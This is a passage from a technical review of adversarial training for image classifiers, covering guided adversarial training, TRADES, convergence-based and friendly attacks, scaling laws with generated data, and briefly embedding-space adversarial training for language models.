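The 11-point gain contradicts Sriramanan and colleagues' statement that using the GAT loss for training alone does not significantly improve robustness. Their statement makes more sense as a comparison with other single-step methods, since 44.21% is only half a point above R-MGM and 1.1 points above Wong and colleagues' method.

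That comparison also shows that the first row is a weak baseline. Half of its loss rewards accuracy on clean images, and the resulting model has 89% clean accuracy but poor robustness. Wong and colleagues gained 10 points over it without a distance term. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the Wong recipe as random noise followed by a step of 1.25 times the budget. So the distance term accounts for most of GAT's gain, but other changes to the training could have produced much of the same gain. The last 3 points put GAT clearly ahead of its single-step rivals, and those do depend on the guided attack.

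Using guided attacks in every training update raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points but lowers it by 0.3 under PGD, so PGD results alone would not show the gain. Accuracy is 7.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD for the network trained on ordinary attacks, and 5.0 points lower for the one trained on guided attacks. Training on guided attacks therefore seems to correct weaknesses that PGD can't find.

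Sriramanan and colleagues give one result for each variant, and identical GAT runs differed by up to 0.8 points under PGD. The 0.8 points from alternating the attacks and the 0.9 lost by guiding the attack without the distance term could therefore be chance, but the 3.1-point difference is probably real.

### Is it circular to train and test with related losses?

The same group designed GAT's training attack and GAMA, and both contain the same distance term. A network may learn to resist the attack it trained on without resisting others, so good results under GAMA could reflect that training rather than general robustness. Sriramanan and colleagues, however, present GAMA as an adaptive attack because it uses knowledge of how GAT trains.

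AutoAttack is the best check on whether GAMA is weaker against GAT models, since it has no distance term and its designers had no part in GAT. On CIFAR-10, GAT's ResNet-18 had 47.76% accuracy under GAMA, 0.46 points more than under AutoAttack. For the other adversarially trained ResNet-18s in the same table, excluding the group's own multi-step method, the gap ranged from 0.12 to 0.73 points. GAMA is therefore no weaker against GAT than against methods that never used the distance term. On MNIST, the gap for GAT was 2.34 points, so this weakness is harder to rule out there.

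Testing GAT with its own attack loss would be misleading. Sriramanan and colleagues tried 18 versions of the adaptive attack, combining either cross-entropy or the margin with a distance term and varying that term's weight, λ, and how it faded. When the attack used cross-entropy and held λ constant at its initial value from training, the CIFAR-10 network kept 52.83% accuracy. With the final value from training, it kept 53.63%, the highest of the 18 results and more than 6 points above the AutoAttack estimate. The strongest version was GAMA with its usual settings.

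These tests rule out the simplest kind of circularity, but they are all variations on one design. None was designed by first working out how GAT's networks fail, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they tailored attacks to other defences. AutoAttack's result is still fairly reassuring, because GAT adds no randomness or unusual layers.

The standard checks for gradient masking are less informative. GAT passed them on CIFAR-10:

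- Accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew.
- Attacks made on other networks barely worked, leaving at least 76.95% accuracy.
- Square Attack left 53.62%, more than the gradient-based GAMA did.
- On 1,000 images, 1,000 restarts of 50-step PGD lowered accuracy only from 53.20% to 52.10%.

A plot of the loss around a test image also looked smooth, yet PGD overestimated the network's robustness by almost 6 points. The checks didn't reveal this because they only detect missing gradients, and the problem was the choice of loss.

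### What later work made of GAT

A year later, Sriramanan and colleagues, who designed GAT, described it as the most effective strategy for single-step training so far but "not on par with multi-step defenses". They attributed this to the distance term, which restricts the output equally in every direction and so prevents the network from learning the true classes as well as it could.

Their replacement, Nuclear-Norm Adversarial Training, stacks the output changes for a whole batch of images into a matrix and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. If the outputs for two images each change by a length of 1, GAT's penalty adds up to 2 whatever the directions of the changes. The nuclear norm is 1.41 if both outputs change in the same direction and 2 if the changes are at right angles, so an attack that maximises it spreads the batch over more wrong classes. In their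 2021 paper, Sriramanan and colleagues report that the new approach, with additions such as averaging the network's weights over time, outperformed both TRADES and PGD training while using much less computation.

Other researchers have objected to how long GAT takes. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes about two hours using a workstation with V100 processors. Each update has to process the clean, noisy and attacked versions of every image, while a plain one-step method can skip the clean version. Jia and colleagues agree that GAT prevents catastrophic overfitting but say that its regularisation takes much more time. They attribute its success to stronger training attacks, although the training loss contributed more in the ablation.

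Their own method starts each one-step attack from information saved in earlier epochs instead of random noise. It also penalises the squared distance between the model's outputs for the saved starting point and the new attack. They report 49.00% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 73 minutes of training. A related method, in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), reached about 46.79% with a different learning-rate schedule and trained about 1.4 times as fast as GAT. Differences in schedules and hardware make these figures hard to compare with the 2020 ones, but they suggest that information from earlier epochs can give a one-step attack a good starting direction in less training time than GAT's guidance.

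## Do stronger training attacks help when training is already thorough?

Stronger training attacks help a little at best when training is already thorough. TRADES already takes ten attack steps per image, and using guided attacks in it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.87 points on one network and 0.14 on another. Between 2020 and 2024, the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 59.53% to 73.71%. Most of that rise seems to come from more training images and larger networks, because the record network of 2024 was still trained with an ordinary ten-step attack.

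### Guided attacks inside TRADES

Sriramanan and colleagues call their combination of the two methods TR-GAT. It keeps the training loss of TRADES. Every second update replaces the usual TRADES attack with ten steps of GAMA-FW, the Frank-Wolfe variant, with a constant λ. Using GAMA-FW in every update also helped, but less.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
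| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.73% | 52.16% | 48.75% |
| ResNet-18 | TR-GAT | 81.32% | 53.22% | 49.62% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92% | 55.56% | 53.18% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TR-GAT | 83.58% | 56.89% | 53.32% |

On the WideResNet, TR-GAT lost 1.34 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.14 points of robustness. Its lead under PGD was 1.33 points, which again overstates the guided method's advantage. Each row describes a single network, and identical runs of single-step GAT differed by up to 0.8 points under PGD, so even the ResNet-18 gain could be partly due to chance.

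The WideResNet comparison puts TR-GAT at a slight disadvantage because it was attacked with a budget of 8/255, about a tenth of a colour level larger than the 0.031 used on the TRADES network. The TRADES network's accuracy falls by about 4 points per level on average, so the larger budget could account for 0.4 points. TR-GAT's true gain may therefore be closer to half a point, which is still small.

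Sriramanan and colleagues explain the small gain by saying that the amount of training data limits multi-step training, while attack strength limits single-step training. They didn't test this by training TR-GAT on more data, but their tests of GAMA offer some support. A network by Carmon and colleagues, trained using TRADES with extra images, kept 6.5 points more accuracy under GAMA than the original TRADES network.

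Guidance may also add little because the TRADES attack already pushes the model's output away from its output on the clean image. TR-GAT's small advantage may come more from the Frank-Wolfe update than from the guidance, since TR-GAT keeps λ constant, and a constant λ brought no gain in the ten-step tests of GAMA.

### Does a better-converged attack train a better model?

An attack can be weak because it stopped before reaching a peak of the loss. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to measure this. For an altered image $x^k$ made from a clean image $x^0$, their measure is

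$$c(x^k) = \varepsilon \,\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, g \rangle,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x^k$ and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of its entries. It estimates how much the loss could still rise within the budget if the loss were linear. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and an image has only three numbers, with gradients of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2 per level. The attack has changed them by +8, −8 and +2. The first two have gone as far as they can in the useful direction, but the third could rise by another 6 levels, so the measure is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. A value of zero means that the attack has converged.

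Wang and colleagues trained small networks with several attack step sizes. The most robust networks were trained on better-converged attacks in the last epoch, although the average loss of those attacks was almost the same for every network. Adding steps made little difference once the attack had enough to cross the budget. Training with 10 to 40 steps, each a sixth of the budget in size, gave very similar robustness.

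Early in training, well-converged attacks seemed to hurt robustness. Replacing PGD with one-step FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs made the final network more robust. Wang and colleagues used this finding to develop dynamic training, which stops the attack on each image once the convergence measure falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to zero by epoch 100, so the attacks get stronger during training.

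On a WideResNet, dynamic training scored 2.9 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' PGD training under 20-step PGD, but only 0.5 points higher under a 30-step attack on the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. These results are better evidence about weak early attacks than about strong late ones, because dynamic training never uses more than the ten steps that ordinary PGD training uses. The link between late convergence and robustness is a correlation across step sizes.

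Convergence also doesn't guarantee a strong attack. An attack can converge perfectly and still miss an adversarial example, which is the failure guidance is meant to prevent. In the earlier one-number example, PGD stopped at the right-hand edge without finding the adversarial example. The convergence measure there is exactly zero, because the gradient still points right and the attack can go no further.

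The theory behind dynamic training doesn't cover this case. Wang and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point, up to an error proportional to the largest value of the measure remaining after the attack. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave within each image's budget, and so has only one peak. Real networks don't meet this assumption, since PGD would rarely get stuck if they did.

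### Can a training attack be too strong?

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2020) argues that the attack with the highest loss is often the wrong one to train on. Raising the loss on an altered image that already fools the model can move the image deep into the region where the model places another class. The network then has to separate, for example, altered cats from real dogs that have almost identical representations in its internal layers, which can reduce its accuracy on unaltered images.

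Friendly adversarial training runs PGD on each image until the model misclassifies it, then takes up to three more steps and stops. If the model never misclassifies the image, the attack runs to its usual limit. The attack therefore gets longer as the model becomes more robust, without the schedule that dynamic training needs. Stopping early also saves computation, since many images need only a few steps.

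In five training runs for each of two networks, clean accuracy kept falling as the number of extra steps grew, while robust accuracy stopped improving after about two extra steps.

The table compares these methods on WideResNets. "Double budget" means that training used 16/255, while every test used 8/255 or 0.031.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Margin attack, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
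| PGD training | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, double budget | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| Friendly TRADES, double budget | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At the standard budget, stopping early raised clean accuracy by about 2 points and left accuracy under the margin attack almost unchanged. This is good evidence that milder attacks preserve accuracy, but the claim that they also produce stronger models has less support. With TRADES and a doubled training budget, the friendly version gained half a point under PGD and lost 0.1 points under the margin attack.

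These results don't include AutoAttack, which reversed PGD's ranking of GAT and TRADES. Gains of 2 to 4 points under PGD alone are therefore weak evidence. Under the margin attack, which is closer to the strong modern attacks, the gains are less than 2 points.

The two methods are more alike than the arguments for them. Both start with mild attacks and strengthen them as the model improves. They differ in the last part of training, when dynamic training runs every attack to its limit and friendly training still stops soon after the attack succeeds. Neither study tried an attack substantially stronger than ten-step PGD. TR-GAT used a stronger one, GAMA-FW. In tests on the TRADES network, ten steps of GAMA-FW lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than ten steps of PGD on cross-entropy, but training on it added less than one point of robustness.

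### What other changes to training achieve

Gains of this size look modest beside those from other changes. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks, varying the loss, the data, the network size and other choices. They tested their baseline, a WideResNet trained on ten-step PGD, with a combination of self-adjusting PGD and the multi-targeted attack. This combination gives nearly the same figures as AutoAttack.

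| Change to the baseline | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.80% | – |
| TRADES loss | 51.91% | 1.1 |
| Network with five times as many weights | 52.91% | 2.1 |
| 500,000 extra images | 58.41% | 7.6 |
| Extra images and the TRADES loss | 59.45% | 8.7 |

The extra images come from a photo collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. They had no labels for this purpose, so an ordinary classifier labeled them, presumably with some errors. The images still helped far more than changing the loss did. Averaging the network's weights during training, which takes almost no extra computation, helped about as much as switching to TRADES.

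Gowal and colleagues also report that using more than ten attack steps brought no significant improvement, while using fewer than seven often led to gradient masking. Wang and colleagues likewise found that training with 10 to 40 steps gives similar results. The attack has to be good enough to prevent masking, but beyond that point more steps seem to add little. Changing the attack's loss can strengthen it more than running it for longer.

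Combining the most useful changes gave 57.20% without extra images and 65.88% with them. The best earlier figures were 53.74% and 59.53%.

The same experiments show why new training methods need strong tests. One large network, trained with extra images and MART, a method similar to TRADES that treats misclassified images differently, scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD. The stronger attacks reduced this to 60.63%, so PGD had overstated the network's robustness by more than any of the gains in the table.

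### Hundreds of millions of generated images

If data is the limit, adding much more of it should keep helping. Photographs that match CIFAR-10 are hard to collect, so researchers began using image generators instead. A 2023 network trained on generated images reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with scale. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, in more than 200 combinations. They also varied the quality of the images. Their largest network trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images, with some original CIFAR-10 images mixed in. It scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

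The training attack in this work is ten-step PGD within the TRADES method, with steps of 2/255. Gowal and colleagues used the same number and size of steps four years earlier. The later network also has better clean accuracy, whereas TR-GAT lowered clean accuracy. This is good evidence that data and scale were limiting multi-step training, although the learning-rate schedule and other details changed too.

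A formula fitted to the smaller runs helps separate the effects. For perfectly realistic generated images, it predicts a loss of

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The loss is the one that TRADES minimises, and a second fitted line converts it to robust accuracy, as $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. With 100 million weights and 100 million images, the predicted accuracy is 73.0%. Ten times as many weights would raise it to 75.6%, and ten times as many images would raise it to 77.4%. (These figures are for a 40-step margin attack, which typically leaves about a point more accuracy than AutoAttack.)

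Part of the gain came from using computation better. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% with the same training computation as the 2023 record holder, which had 267 million weights. The smaller network achieved this by training on more images. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

### Where to spend the computation

The attack uses most of the computation in multi-step training. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this computation in forward passes, each of which runs an image through the network once. Ten attack steps take 20 passes, the clean output takes one and the TRADES update takes six, for a total of 27. An ordinary training update takes three.

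Doubling the attack to 20 steps would raise the total from 27 to 47 passes, or 74% more. The same computation would allow training on 74% more images. For the example with 100 million weights and 100 million images, the formula predicts that the extra images would add about 1.3 points. A longer attack would have to add more than that to be a better use of the computation, and the evidence from Wang and from Gowal suggests that it wouldn't.

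This objection doesn't apply to guided attacks, because GAMA-FW takes the same ten steps as the attack it replaces, and TRADES already computes the clean output. A gain of half a point would be worth having for almost no extra computation. We don't know whether it would hold at large scale, because Sriramanan and colleagues changed only the attack and Bartoldson and colleagues changed only the data. A useful experiment would train one network on guided attacks and another on ordinary ones, with tens of millions of generated images for each.

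The formula can't settle this either, because it has no term for the strength of the attack. Any robustness lost by training with weak attacks would be included in its constant, 0.48. A stronger attack might lower that constant, or the extra data might make the choice of attack irrelevant.

### Images that also fool people

Because of that constant, the predicted loss is 0.48 and the predicted accuracy about 90% even with unlimited weights and unlimited perfect images. Reaching that limit by scale alone is impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors, whereas their best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

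Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the remaining errors were caused by flaws in the network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed their original class clearly. In 39% of those, the attack had made the image look like a different class, so that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

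The study is small and its participants were not independent. Its assumption about the other 7,371 images also favours the participants. The study still casts doubt on the usual defence of the 8/255 budget, that changes within this limit don't alter an image's true label. The close match with the formula's ceiling is suggestive but could be a coincidence.

The finding also gives a new reason to use milder training attacks. If the strongest attack on a robust network can make an image of a horse look like a deer, training on that image teaches the network to call a deer a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues report early signs that training attacks produce such images too. The problem should be rare for weak networks, where the attack's changes usually look like faint noise, and should grow as networks become more robust. Stronger training attacks could therefore become less useful, or even harmful,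 for the most robust networks.

### Language models

The computation needed for attacks is a bigger obstacle for language models, which already take a lot of computation to train. Attacks on them are also slower because their input is made of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can't change a token slightly, only replace it with another, so a search through real text has to try many replacements.

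The model's first layer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attack on the embeddings can follow the gradient in small steps within a limit on the total change, as PGD does with pixels. Training can apply the same idea to hidden activations, the numbers that later layers compute. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that alters the embeddings of pretrained models such as BERT, an early language model, and uses the altered versions as an extra constraint in training.

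An altered embedding usually matches no real token, so training on altered embeddings covers inputs that no user could type and may miss some real ones. Only attacks that use real text can test whether the robustness carries over to real inputs. Those attacks should be adaptive, because fixed tests have made other language-model defences look stronger than they were.
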